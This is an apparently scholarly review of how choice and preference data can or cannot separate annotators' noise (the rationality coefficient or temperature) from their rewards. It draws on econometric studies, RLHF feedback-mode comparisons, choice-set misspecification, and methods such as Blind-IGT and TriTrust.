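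Bradley and Daly report that letting the weights vary by position gave no significant improvement. But the log-likelihood rose by 33 for 45 extra parameters, which gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 66, just above the 5% threshold of 61.7. The repeated answers make such a narrow rejection of constant weights hard to interpret.

The fatigue result has not generalized. *Not bored yet* examined more surveys, using both logit and mixed logit models, and found no clear downward trend in scale from one choice to the next. It concludes that concerns about fatigue, which relied heavily on Bradley and Daly's single dataset, may be overstated.

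### When common preferences fail

Researchers have also clearly rejected equal weights in more recent experiments. *Testing hypothetical bias in a choice experiment* (2022) covers choices between mandarin oranges with different prices and carbon footprints. Hypothetical bias is people's tendency to choose differently when the choice has no real consequences. Separate models for the experiment's four treatments had a combined log-likelihood of −12,718.0, and requiring equal weights lowered it to −12,760.8. With a test statistic of 85.6, the researchers rejected equal weights at the 1% level and analysed each treatment separately. In every treatment, people on average preferred cheaper oranges and smaller footprints.

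Real and hypothetical choices may differ in how preferences vary around the average, even when the average weights are equal up to a common scale. Keane and Wasi (2013), in *The Structure of Consumer Taste Heterogeneity in Revealed vs. Stated Preference Data*, acknowledge that many studies cannot reject this equality of average weights. They then compare household purchases of frozen pizza with an Australian survey about pizza delivery. In the survey, more people chose almost entirely on one or two attributes, and more people chose almost at random. A difference in scale between the datasets could not explain this. Some of the contrast may reflect the difference between buying a pizza in a shop and having one delivered, but Keane and Wasi argue that the two are close enough to compare.

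Poor measurement can also cause a rejection. *Estimating Simplified Main Tour Mode Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference* (2026), an Australian transport report, reports that researchers had to estimate the travel times and costs of options that people had not taken. If the estimated times are less accurate than the costs, the fitted weight on time will usually shrink more than the weight on cost. The weights from real and survey choices will then not lie on one line, even if people's preferences are the same in both.

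A researcher who doubts that real and hypothetical choices reflect the same preferences can still use the survey. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) allows hypothetical choices to follow a different rule from real ones, and the researcher does not need to know that rule. People state how likely they would be to make various choices, and the researcher uses these probabilities to group people with similar unobserved tastes. For example, among commuters who give the same answers, some may really face a fare of 2 euros and others 3. If the answers capture every unobserved taste that matters, the difference in how often the two groups take the train is due to the fare and any other measured differences between their trips. Averaging over all patterns of answers gives the fare's effect for the whole population.

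This method predicts how real choices respond to a change, but it does not estimate the relative noise of the survey. It also requires stated and real choices from the same people. If the two kinds of choices come from separate samples, the data give only upper and lower bounds on the effect.

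## When is a difference in fitted rationality not a difference in noise?

A fitted ratio of 4 between comparisons and clicks means the log-odds for comparisons are four times as large. The pooled model attributes this to noise because it assumes that both modes reflect the same rewards. It also assumes that people choose from the options in the learner's model, and that everyone has the same tastes and β. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the fitted coefficients can differ even when people are equally careful in both modes.

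### A mode that magnifies every reward

Seeing two responses side by side may make every difference between them feel larger. Suppose the reward gaps people perceive in comparisons are k times those in clicks, and the noise is the same in both. The log-odds are β × k × gap for comparisons and β × gap for clicks, so the fitted rationality is k times as high for comparisons. With k = 4, the data would look exactly the same if the gaps were equal and the errors in clicks had four times the standard deviation of those in comparisons.

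No pooled choice data can separate these explanations, because each mode's β and k appear in its likelihood only as a product. Adding a third mode wouldn't help, because it would have its own unknown k. Repeating the questions wouldn't help either. If a person independently chooses the better option with probability p each time, two answers to the same question agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and p depends only on the product. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of language-model responses after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. If all the pairs were equally hard, p would be 80% and β times the reward gap would be 1.39, but we still wouldn't know either factor.

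*Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) shows, for income and travel, that the same problem arises when people differ. Suppose that an average earner's reward falls by 0.2 per euro and 0.04 per minute, and that a high earner would pay twice as much to save a minute. Either money matters half as much to the high earner, with weights of −0.1 and −0.04, or time matters twice as much, with weights of −0.2 and −0.08. If everyone has the same β, the second pair predicts that the high earner makes fewer errors, so the data can distinguish the two explanations. But if β can vary between people, halving the high earner's β under the second explanation makes the predictions identical.

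A learner that only has to weight the feedback modes does not need to distinguish less noise from larger perceived gaps, since both make each answer more informative in the same way. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to reduce errors, because more time or training might reduce the noise in clicks but may do nothing for people who perceive smaller differences when they click.

Magnification is undetectable only if it applies to every reward, including money. If comparisons magnified every reward except money, people would appear willing to pay more for the same improvement when comparing options than when clicking, and this could be detectable in the data.

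### A mode that distorts some rewards more than others

A feedback mode that magnifies the weight on accuracy more than the weight on politeness changes the ratio between them. With at least two reward dimensions, a test of common preferences such as Swait and Louviere's can detect this change, but it doesn't show which mode is closer to what people want. Counting how often two modes disagree is a much weaker test, because noisy answers disagree even when they reflect the same reward.

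Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings from 1 to 7 and comparisons for 500 pairs of responses from the language model Alpaca-7B. They converted the ratings into preferences by taking the higher-rated response in each pair as the preferred one. They also used GPT-3.5-Turbo to collect both kinds of feedback on 42,000 pairs.

| Ratings and comparisons | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
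|---|---|---|
| Favour the same response | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both show a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Only one shows a tie | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Favour opposite responses | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The human ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59.4% of pairs, but most of this disagreement involved ties. Differences between the annotators may also have contributed, because 13 people gave the ratings and another 13 made the comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later incorrectly described the ratings and comparisons as coming from the same annotators.

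Noise alone could explain the reversals. When both modes showed a preference, they favoured opposite responses 34% of the time. Two modes with the same reward would disagree this often if each identified the better response 78% of the time. People in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* disagreed with their own earlier comparisons almost as often as the two modes disagreed here. Reversals were also more common when the ratings were close, as the Boltzmann model predicts.

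Bansal and colleagues argue that annotators valued different qualities when rating responses than when comparing them, but their evidence is mixed. They report in the abstract that annotators rated dense responses higher but favoured accuracy in comparisons. In an example in the paper, however, annotators preferred a dense response in a comparison and marked it down in ratings.

They also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the win rate against a reference model rose by 11.2 points with the comparison-trained reward model and 5.3 with the rating-trained one. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. Each reward model's selections may do better when people give the kind of feedback it was trained on, but the first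 difference could also arise if GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings were noisier than its comparisons, making the rating-trained reward model less accurate. The second difference, 0.7 points on 553 instructions, is well within sampling error.

#### The same people in both modes

Zhao and colleagues had the same people rate and compare the same items, although the items were Chinese paintings, not AI responses. Fifteen experts, five for each category of painting, scored 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities.

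The experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But each expert's comparison ranking used about 24 judgments per painting, while the rating ranking used one. When Zhao and colleagues instead converted the ratings into preferences on the same pairs, all five experts agreed on 28.7% of pairs, compared with 42.4% for direct comparisons. A five-point scale produces many ties, which may account for part of this difference.

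Experts can agree with each other even when a type of feedback distorts their judgments. For example, if rating a painting drew every expert's attention to its colours, the experts might agree more while all giving colour too much weight. A better test of distortion would check whether each expert's score gaps from ratings are proportional to those from comparisons. Zhao and colleagues plan to release the individual judgments, which would make this test possible.

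#### Language models as judges

With language-model judges, researchers can change one feature of a response and measure the effect on both comparisons and scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two responses each of four models preferred, then rewrote the other response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time when comparing the two and 9% when scoring each response from 1 to 7.

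Scaling up every reward by the same factor would not explain this, because it never changes which response has the higher reward. But the scores may have been too coarse to reflect small preferences of any kind. In a separate test with responses that followed their instructions equally well, the judges gave identical scores to 85–93% of pairs but declared a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons.

To measure distortion, we need to compare the effects of style and quality. Suppose that breaking an instruction changes the log-odds by 2 in comparisons and 0.5 in scores, while an assertive tone changes them by 1 and 0.05. The effect of quality is then 4 times as large in comparisons as in scores, but the effect of tone is 20 times as large, so no single pair of rationality coefficients, one per mode, fits both.

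*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests for a shared utility more directly, by asking language models about single items and about pairs of offers. The answers showed large, statistically significant departures from a single utility in dollars. The paper proposes asking people the same questions to see whether they are more consistent.

#### Errors that lean one way

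Errors may also lean in one direction within a mode. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether annotators have stable preferences, using ratings from people who scored identical or similar content more than once. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. On PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points lower on average, on a 100-point scale, than the rest.

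Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is not symmetric noise. But the limits of the rating scale could produce the same pattern. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and careless ratings of very harmful prompts can only be too low. In a linear rating model with symmetric noise, either effect could look like a difference in reward.

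### A wrong choice set

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Here β is fixed, so the robot's mistake changes the inferred reward. If another kind of feedback has already determined the rewards, the mistake changes the fitted β instead.

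Suppose options A, B and C have known rewards of 3, 1 and 0, and a person with β = 1 overlooks one of them. The learner assumes the person considered all three and fits β by maximum likelihood, which here means choosing the β at which the model's predicted average reward equals the average reward of the person's choices.

| Options considered | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
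| A, B and C | 84% | 11% | 4% | 1 |
| A and B | 88% | 12% | 0% | 1.19 |
| A and C | 95% | 0% | 5% | 1.44 |
| B and C | 0% | 73% | 27% | −0.47 |

Overlooking a poor option makes the person look more careful, because they cannot choose it by mistake. If they overlook the best option, they look worse than random, so a learner that rules out negative values of β would estimate it as zero. If the same person's comparisons have β = 1, the ratio of the two coefficients reflects what they noticed rather than how carefully they chose.

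A choice outside the assumed set proves that the set is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then fall back on a safe policy. When every choice lies inside the set, the error can still show up in the frequencies. In the second row of the table, the fitted model predicts that the person picks C 2.5% of the time. If the model were right, the chance of never seeing C in 200 choices would be less than 1%. This check is of little use for demonstrations, because most of the thousands of possible trajectories will never appear even if the assumed set is right.

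People's choice sets can also depend on their tastes. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019), an econometric study, allows choice sets and tastes to be related in any way among people who face the same observed conditions. Someone who never picks an option may dislike it or may never have considered it.

Freedman and colleagues used small grid worlds with a goal and patches of lava to simulate how a robot's errors about a person's choice set affect the rewards it learns. The median loss was zero for every type of error they tested, but the average loss varied widely. The worst losses came when the two sets only partly overlapped and the best demonstration was in the robot's assumed set but not in the person's. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which crossed lava. The robot's assumed set also contained a route that avoided lava,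 so when the person crossed lava, the robot inferred badly wrong rewards.

### Single actions and whole trajectories

A demonstration can have two quite different coefficients, depending on whether the model treats it as a series of actions or as one choice of trajectory. Suppose a person reaches a fork where the left branch is a single path with a reward of 1 and the right branch splits into eight paths with a reward of 0 each.

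If the person chooses one action at a time, assumes perfect choices afterwards and has β = 1, they go left 73% of the time. A trajectory model treats the same behaviour as a choice among nine paths:

P(left) = exp(β) / (exp(β) + 8)

The trajectory model needs β = 1 + ln 8, or 3.08, to match 73%. If the same person compares finished trajectories with β = 1, their demonstrations seem exactly as rational as their comparisons under the action model, but about three times as rational under the trajectory model. With 64 paths on the right instead of 8, the trajectory model would need β = 5.16.

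An experimenter could tell the two models apart by changing the number of paths. With only one path on the right, the action model still predicts 73%, but the trajectory model with β = 3.08 predicts 96%. If the action model instead uses soft Q-values, including the 1/β factor, it makes the same predictions as the trajectory model at the same β, provided the task involves no chance or discounting.

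When chance affects the outcome, fitting the trajectory model can count bad luck as error. Suppose that pressing a button is the only possible action, and that it pays 2 or 0 with equal probability. The fitted β is then 0, because the higher reward occurs no more often than the lower one, even though the person could not have made a mistake. Planning errors such as short-sightedness can also change the fitted β, even if the person carries out the plan perfectly.

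### Averaging over different people

Pooling people's answers can make a mode look noisy even when the choice set and the kind of coefficient are right. Suppose Anna and Ben each answer the same question many times, and the learner fits one β to all their answers. In the first row below, they have the same tastes but different amounts of noise, and in the second, they have the same β but different tastes.

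| Difference | Anna | Ben | Chooses A: Anna | Chooses A: Ben | Chooses A: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | β = 2, gap 2 | β = 0, gap 2 | 98.2% | 50% | 74.1% |
| Tastes | β = 1, gap 4 | β = 1, gap 0 | 98.2% | 50% | 74.1% |

In both rows the average β is 1 and the average reward gap between A and B is 2. A single person with those values would choose A 88% of the time. In the pooled answers A is chosen 74.1% of the time, so the fitted β is only 0.53. The pooled rate is lower because choice probabilities level off near 100%, so Anna's stronger preference cannot make up for Ben's indifference. If one of them preferred A by 2 and the other preferred B by 2, the pooled answers would be split equally and the fitted β would be 0, however careful they both were.

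A feedback mode that draws on a wide range of people can therefore look noisier than one that draws on a few similar annotators. Repeated answers from each person can reveal that people differ. In either row of the table, two answers from the same person agree 73% of the time, compared with 62% if everyone chose A with probability 74.1%. The higher agreement shows that Anna and Ben differ, but not whether they differ in noise or in taste.

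The effect can be large in real data. Hess and Rose analysed 17,020 hypothetical route choices by 2,197 people in Denmark in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* With the same weights for everyone, the cost weight was −0.058 and the time weight was −0.037. When the weights could vary between people, the average cost weight was −0.318, more than five times as large, and the average time weight was −0.109, about three times as large. Using the same weights for everyone had therefore changed their ratio as well as their size.

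### Do people differ in noise or in taste?

Economists disagree about whether a model can separate the two kinds of difference. In an ordinary mixed logit model, person n has weights w + eₙ, where w is the average and eₙ is a personal deviation, usually drawn from a normal distribution. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, add a personal coefficient βₙ, which is always positive and follows a lognormal distribution. In the version closest to most of their data, the weights are

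βₙ (w + eₙ)

In all ten surveys, which covered medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards, a model in which βₙ varied between people scored better on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters, than one in which only tastes varied. In one of the surveys on genetic tests, letting only βₙ vary added one parameter and raised the log-likelihood from −3,717 to −3,223.

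Fiebig and colleagues attribute the better fit to two kinds of people whom normally distributed tastes describe poorly. Some decide almost entirely on one attribute. In one pizza survey, 24 of 328 people always chose fresh ingredients and 27 always chose the lower price. Others choose almost at random, which an ordinary mixed logit can reproduce only if all of a person's weights happen to be small at once. Giving each person their own βₙ allows for both kinds. In 68 of 80 simulated datasets, BIC correctly indicated whether βₙ varied.

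Hess and Rose object that choices reveal only the product of βₙ and the person's tastes. A large βₙ makes all of a person's weights large, but a model with correlated tastes can produce the same pattern with no variation in noise. They think the new model fits better because multiplying a lognormal variable by a normal one gives a more flexible distribution of weights. Fiebig and colleagues themselves acknowledge that variation in βₙ is observationally equivalent to scaling all of a person's weights up or down together.

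The Danish data illustrate the objection. The table gives the log-likelihood for different assumptions about tastes, with and without variation in βₙ.

| Distribution of tastes | Same β for everyone | β varies |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | −9,663.6 | −9,367.5 |
| Normal, correlated | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 |
| Lognormal, independent | −9,462.8 | −9,326.5 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 |

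A large improvement in fit from letting β vary need not mean that people differ in noise, because the improvement depends on the distribution assumed for tastes. With correlated normal tastes, letting β vary improves the log-likelihood by 307. With correlated lognormal tastes, it improves by only 2.8, and Hess and Rose attribute even this to simulation error. The product of two lognormal variables is lognormal, so correlated lognormal tastes can already produce whatever a varying β would add. For the same reason, independent lognormal tastes with a varying β fit as well as correlated lognormal tastes with a fixed β, and both models have five parameters.

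Hess and Rose have the stronger argument about identification. Fiebig and colleagues do not refute it with their simulations, because they generated the data from the same normal and lognormal distributions that the fitted models assume. Their surveys do show that assuming normally distributed tastes leaves out something important about how people's weights vary, whatever its cause.

Choice data can sometimes rule out noise as the only difference between people. When Hess and Rose let β vary between people but gave everyone the same relative weights, the log-likelihood was −10,257.3, far below that of any model with varying tastes. The estimated value of an hour's travel also fell to 8.65 kroner, from 37.91 in the model with no variation. People therefore seem to differ in how they trade time against money, not only in how noisily they choose.

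Hess and Rose recommend learning more about noise by linking β to measured characteristics of the person or the task, or by adding a separate measurement, such as how engaged people were with the survey. Fiebig and colleagues tried both personal characteristics and task complexity, with little success. Even a strong link would need careful interpretation, because an engaged respondent may make fewer mistakes or may care more about the outcome.

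## Can the temperature be learned together with the reward?

A learner can estimate the temperature, 1/β, together with the reward once a convention or an anchor sets the reward's unit. A convention adds no information because it only picks one of many equivalent descriptions of the same behaviour. An anchor is information from outside the choices, such as a price, so unlike a convention, it can be false.

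### Five ways to set the unit

The traveller's fitted reward falls by 0.1 per minute and 0.25 per euro. These numbers are β times the weights on time and money, so the traveller's β depends on how the learner sets the unit of reward.

| Method | Kind | Traveller's β | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 1 | Convention | 1 | Differences in noise look like differences in reward |
| Reward weights of length 1 | Convention | 0.27 | β depends on the units of time and money |
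| Bayesian prior on reward size | Convention, unless the prior comes from measurements | Depends on the prior | More choices of the same kind cannot correct the prior |
| Price coefficient fixed at −1 | Anchor | 0.25 per euro | A euro may matter more to some people than to others |
| Feedback on a known reward | Anchor | Measured in a separate task | β may be different in the new task |

RLHF usually fixes β at 1. The standard reward model in Liu, Shi and Sun's survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), has no separate β, so it measures reward in units of the annotators' noise. The survey also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO's β is a different parameter, which sets the penalty for drifting from the original model. For each pair of responses, DPO measures how far the log-probability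 of each has moved from its value under the original model, and multiplies the difference by β. A flexible model can offset a smaller β by moving further, so comparisons cannot determine this β either, and the developer has to choose it.

If the length of the weights is set to 1, the same choices give the traveller a β of 0.27 when time is in minutes and 6.0 when it is in hours. Two researchers who use this convention can compare their values of β only if they also measure every feature in the same units.

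A prior on the size of the reward sets the unit less rigidly. Suppose unlimited comparisons of A and B have shown that β times the reward gap is exactly 2. In the learner's prior, β and the gap are independent and lognormal, each with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. The posterior median of β is then 1.41, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 5.7. If the prior median of the gap were 10 instead, the posterior median of β would be 0.45. Such a prior is an anchor if it comes from gaps measured elsewhere. Otherwise, the estimate of β mostly reflects a guess.

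A price gives β a concrete meaning, since a β of 0.25 per euro implies that the traveller's Gumbel errors have a standard deviation of about 5 euros. Bierlaire (2025), in *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification*, uses this method on 6,768 Swiss choices between a train, a car and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed railway. He fixes the cost weight at −1 and estimates a separate scale for each of two groups of travellers. The scales are 1.49 and 0.36, so the estimated noise is about four times as large in the group with the lower scale. But this assumes that both groups put the same weights on time and money, and the difference could also mean that one group cares more about both.

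### Calibration on a known reward

An experimenter can also measure β in a task where the reward is known. Suppose people try to pick the option worth more points, and they choose correctly 88% of the time when the options differ by 2 points. The log-odds of a correct choice are about 2, so β is about 1 per point. Freedman and colleagues estimate β for teachers in the same way when the utility gap is known, and Ghosal and colleagues also calibrate β on known rewards.

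Using several known gaps also tests the Boltzmann model. With β = 1 per point, people should choose correctly 73% of the time when the gap is 1 point and 95% when it is 3. If the log-odds do not grow in proportion to the gap, no single β describes the task.

The purpose of calibration is to use the fitted β where the reward is unknown. If the same people choose response A over response B with log-odds of 2, the learner divides by the calibrated β and concludes that A is better by 2 points. In general,

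estimated gap = (β in the new task / calibrated β) × true gap

The estimate is correct only if people err equally in both tasks. If responses are harder to judge than points and β falls to 0.5, the true gap is 4 points, not 2. The new reward must also be measured in the same unit as the points. Points in a laboratory game can't be converted into response quality unless people sometimes have to trade one for the other.

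Ordinary choices in the new task cannot reveal either problem, because both change only the scale of the estimated gaps. The experimenter can avoid the transfer by adding points to the new task. If people choose A over B with log-odds of 2 but are indifferent when B comes with a bonus of 2 points, then A is better by 2 points and β is 1 per point. This assumes that people value the points the same way whichever response they come with.

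Calibrating one feedback mode is enough if pooling has already determined the ratios between the modes' β values. For example, if β is 1 per point for comparisons and comparisons have four times the β of clicks, then β is 0.25 per point for clicks.

### Blind-IGT: temperature and reward in competitive games

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* presents Blind-IGT, a method that learns the temperature and the reward from play in two-player zero-sum games. Both players make Boltzmann choices with the same temperature τ, and the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights θ.

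For any action and a fixed reference action, the difference in expected payoff equals τ times the log-odds. Collecting these equations for both players gives

X θ = τ y

The vector y contains the log-odds of each action against the reference action. Each row of X contains the corresponding difference in expected features, which depends on how often the opponent plays each action. If the players have m and n actions, there are m + n − 2 equations.

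Observed play gives both X and y, so dividing by τ leaves an ordinary linear regression for θ/τ. The paper describes the problem as bilinear because both θ and τ are unknown, but the regression leaves only the split between them undetermined. The paper resolves this by assuming that θ has a known length C.

#### When the solution is unique

Under that assumption, Theorem 4.4 proves that the play determines θ and τ uniquely if and only if two conditions hold:

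- X has rank d, which means that every change in the weights would alter at least one of the log-odds.
- The players do not choose uniformly at random, so y is not zero.

The rank condition implies the other one here. If X has rank d and θ is not zero, then Xθ is not zero, so y is not zero.

If the rank condition fails, many combinations of θ and τ fit the play even when C is known. In that case, the paper constructs a set that contains all of them with high probability, given an upper limit on τ.

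#### The estimator

The estimator, called Normalized Least Squares, counts how often each player takes each action and computes X and y from these frequencies. It then regresses y on X to estimate θ/τ. Dividing C by the length of this estimated vector gives the estimated temperature, and multiplying the vector by that temperature gives the estimated weights.

Suppose there are two features and the regression gives (1.5, 2), a vector of length 2.5. If the true length of θ is 5, the temperature is 5/2.5 = 2 and the weights are (3, 4). The next table shows what happens if C is wrong.

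| Assumed length C | Estimated temperature | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| 5 (correct) | 2 | (3, 4) |
| 50 | 20 | (30, 40) |

The estimated temperature is the true temperature multiplied by C, the assumed length of the weights, and divided by their true length. The direction of the weights, here 3 to 4, does not change. The paper confirms this in simulations with a true length of 5, a true temperature of 2, 20 actions per player and eight features. As the assumed length rose from a tenth of the true length to ten times the true length, the estimated temperature rose in proportion, while the error in the direction of the weights stayed low.

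#### Convergence and comparison with a fixed temperature

With N observations of play, the errors in the weights and the temperature shrink in proportion to N^(−1/2), so quadrupling the observations halves them. The proof requires every action to have some minimum probability, because the log-odds of very rare actions are hard to estimate. In simulations with ten actions per player and five features, the fitted exponents were −0.49 for the weights and −0.48 for the temperature. If C is wrong, the estimates converge at the same rate, but to values of the wrong size.

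The paper also extends the method to games that move through several states. There, the method assumes that the length of the weight vector behind the Q-values is known. This length is even harder to know in advance because Q-values include the results of future play.

One experiment compares Blind-IGT with an earlier method that needs the temperature in advance. The true temperature was 2, the true weights had length 1, and each method saw 10,000 observations.

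| Method | What it assumed | Error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blind-IGT | Length 1 (correct) | 0.12 |
| Earlier method | Temperature 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Earlier method | Temperature 1 | 0.50 |
| Earlier method | Temperature 4 | 1.04 |

Nearly all of the error in the last two rows is in the length of the weight vector. Its true length is 1, so assuming half the true temperature halves the weights and gives an error of 0.5, and assuming double the temperature doubles them and gives an error of 1.

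The paper presents these results as strong support for estimating the temperature, but the comparison gave Blind-IGT the correct length for the weights and the earlier method the wrong temperature. If Blind-IGT had been given a length of 2, its error would also have been about 1. With Blind-IGT, the learner needs to know the length instead of the temperature. This helps if someone has measured the size of the weights. Otherwise, the length is only a convention, and so is the resulting temperature.

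### Rationality that depends on the annotator

In RLHF, many annotators judge the same kind of responses, and some are more reliable than others. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict each annotator's rationality from background information x, such as age or familiarity with language models:

β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ·ψ(x)

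The functions ψ₀ and ψ are known, and the learner estimates γ. The reward is again a weighted sum of features with unknown weights θ. If z is the difference in features between two responses, the log-odds of preferring one to the other are β(x) × θ·z.

The fixed coefficient of 1 on ψ₀ sets the unit. For example, let ψ₀ be 1 for everyone and ψ be 1 for experts and 0 for others. Non-experts then have β = 1 by convention, and experts have β = 1 + γ. If the log-odds for A over B are 2 among non-experts and 3 among experts, the reward gap is 2 and γ is 0.5. As with feedback modes, the data determine only the ratio of the two β values, which is 1.5.

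Liu and colleagues fit the model by alternating gradient descent, repeatedly taking a small step to improve θ with γ fixed, then a small step to improve γ with θ fixed. Each half of the problem is convex, so it has no misleading local optima, but the joint problem is not convex. The printed algorithm leaves ψ₀ out of both steps, so anyone who implemented it as printed would remove the term that sets the unit. The omission is probably a misprint, because the derivation in the supplement includes ψ₀.

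If the algorithm starts close enough to the true values, the squared error after T rounds with n comparisons is at most

ρᵀb² + c log(1/δ) / ((1 − ρ)n)

with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/n. Here b measures how far away the algorithm may start, c is a constant and ρ is between 0 and 1. The term with ρᵀ is the remaining optimisation error, which vanishes with more rounds, and the other term is sampling error. Liu and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for the reward and for γ.

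The convergence proof assumes that the features and parameters are bounded, that ψ₀ is not zero for everyone, and that both the annotators and the responses vary enough. It also requires weak coupling, which limits how strongly errors in γ can affect the estimate of θ and vice versa. The confidence intervals further require a positive definite information matrix, which rules out directions in which the likelihood is locally flat.

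#### Why a non-zero ψ₀ is not enough

Liu and colleagues write that a non-zero ψ₀ ensures that the data can distinguish γ from θ. This is not true if some weighted sum of the functions in ψ equals ψ₀. The simplest case is when both contain a constant. Let ψ₀ be 1 as before, but let ψ contain both a constant 1 and the indicator for experts. Two different settings then give the same log-odds of 2 and 3:

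| Reward gap | γ | β, non-experts | β, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 |

In general, suppose ψ₀(x) = c·ψ(x) for some fixed vector c. Then β(x) = (c + γ)·ψ(x). Replacing γ by kγ + (k − 1)c multiplies every annotator's β by k, and dividing θ by k cancels the change. The right condition is therefore that no weighted sum of the functions in ψ equals ψ₀ for every annotator.

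The weak-coupling assumption does exclude this case. It states that

M < min(λ₁, λ₂) / (6c₀)

where M is the size of the block of the information matrix that links θ and γ. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ measure how much variation there is in the data for estimating θ and γ respectively. The constant c₀ is large enough that p(1 − p) is at least 1/c₀ for every choice probability p that the model's bounds allow.

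If ψ₀ lies in the span of ψ, the likelihood is flat in the direction that changes θ by −θ and γ by u = γ + c. The information matrix I must give zero in that direction, so

I_θθ θ = I_θγ u and I_γγ u = I_γθ θ

The left-hand sides are at least (λ₁/c₀)|θ| and (λ₂/c₀)|u| long, and the right-hand sides are at most M|u| and M|θ| long. Multiplying the two inequalities and cancelling |θ||u| gives M² ≥ λ₁λ₂/c₀², so M is at least min(λ₁, λ₂)/c₀, which is six times the limit in the assumption. The assumption behind the confidence intervals also excludes this case, because the information matrix has a flat direction.

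The theorems therefore still hold, but in practice it is not enough to check that ψ₀ is nonzero. Weak coupling is also hard to check for in advance, because it depends on the true values of θ and γ.

#### Simulations and language-model data

In the simulations, x is a single normally distributed number and β(x) = x + x³/2 + x²/3. This has the same sign as x, so half of the simulated annotators tend to prefer the worse response. The model is identifiable because x is not a weighted sum of x² and x³, and the coefficient of +1 on x determines both the signs and the unit. Over 2,000 trials, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true parameters 95–96% of the time. However, the intervals were wide, averaging 1.26 with 600 comparisons, while the true parameters were between 0.25 and 0.5. The method worked here even though a normally distributed x violates the assumption of bounded features.

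Liu and colleagues then used 42,306 comparisons that they derived from annotators' ratings in PRISM. They coded each category of the annotators' characteristics, such as an age group, as a 0-or-1 indicator. They used the first indicator as ψ₀ and the rest as ψ.

This choice causes a problem however the categories are coded. If every category has an indicator, the indicators for any one characteristic add up to 1. The first indicator then equals the sum of the indicators for another characteristic minus the other indicators for its own characteristic, so it lies in the span of ψ. If each characteristic instead has a baseline category without an indicator, as the paper's interpretation of the coefficients suggests, someone in all the baseline categories has β = 0, so the model assumes they answer at random. Setting ψ₀ to 1 for everyone and leaving the baseline categories out of ψ would avoid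 both problems.

The fitted coefficients suggest that annotators aged 55 to 64 were more rational than the baseline group (by 0.283) and that annotators unsure whether they had used language models directly were less rational (by 0.079). The reported confidence intervals may be much too narrow. For ages 35 to 44, the interval runs from 0.183 to 0.192. Even if every annotator had been in this age group, such precision would require a typical reward gap of more than 4 between the responses in a pair. The two pairs printed in the paper, which come from another set of prompts, have gaps of 0.02 and 1.55. The intervals also treat all comparisons as independent, although many come from the same person's ratings.

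Finally, Liu and colleagues used the uncertainty in the reward to choose among several responses, picking the one with the highest lower confidence limit instead of the highest estimate. A separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, gave the cautious choices a higher average score in 17 of 20 comparisons, usually by a small margin. Both methods used the same learned reward, so these results do not show whether estimating each annotator's rationality improved that reward.

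### Trust that can be negative

An annotator who consistently prefers the worse response is as informative as a reliable one if the learner reverses the answers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in TriTrust, which learns one reward function and a trust weight αₖ for each annotator k. The log-odds of a preference are αₖ times the reward gap, so αₖ is a rationality coefficient that can be negative.

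TriTrust divides all the weights by the largest absolute weight. This sets the unit but leaves the signs open, the same ambiguity that arises when feedback modes rank the options in opposite orders. If three annotators prefer A to B with log-odds of 2 and a fourth prefers B to A just as strongly, weights of 1, 1, 1 and −1 with a reward gap of 2 fit as well as weights of −1, −1, −1 and 1 with a gap of −2. An agent trained on the wrong version would pursue what people want it to avoid.

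Hosseini and colleagues prove that this reversal and an additive constant are the only remaining ambiguities if the comparisons link all the options and the annotators have enough comparisons in common. To choose between the two versions, they assume that most of the informative annotators are reliable. All annotators start with equal weights and every reward starts at zero, so the first training step fits the majority's preferences. Annotators who agree with the reward learned so far then get larger weights, while those who consistently disagree get negative ones.

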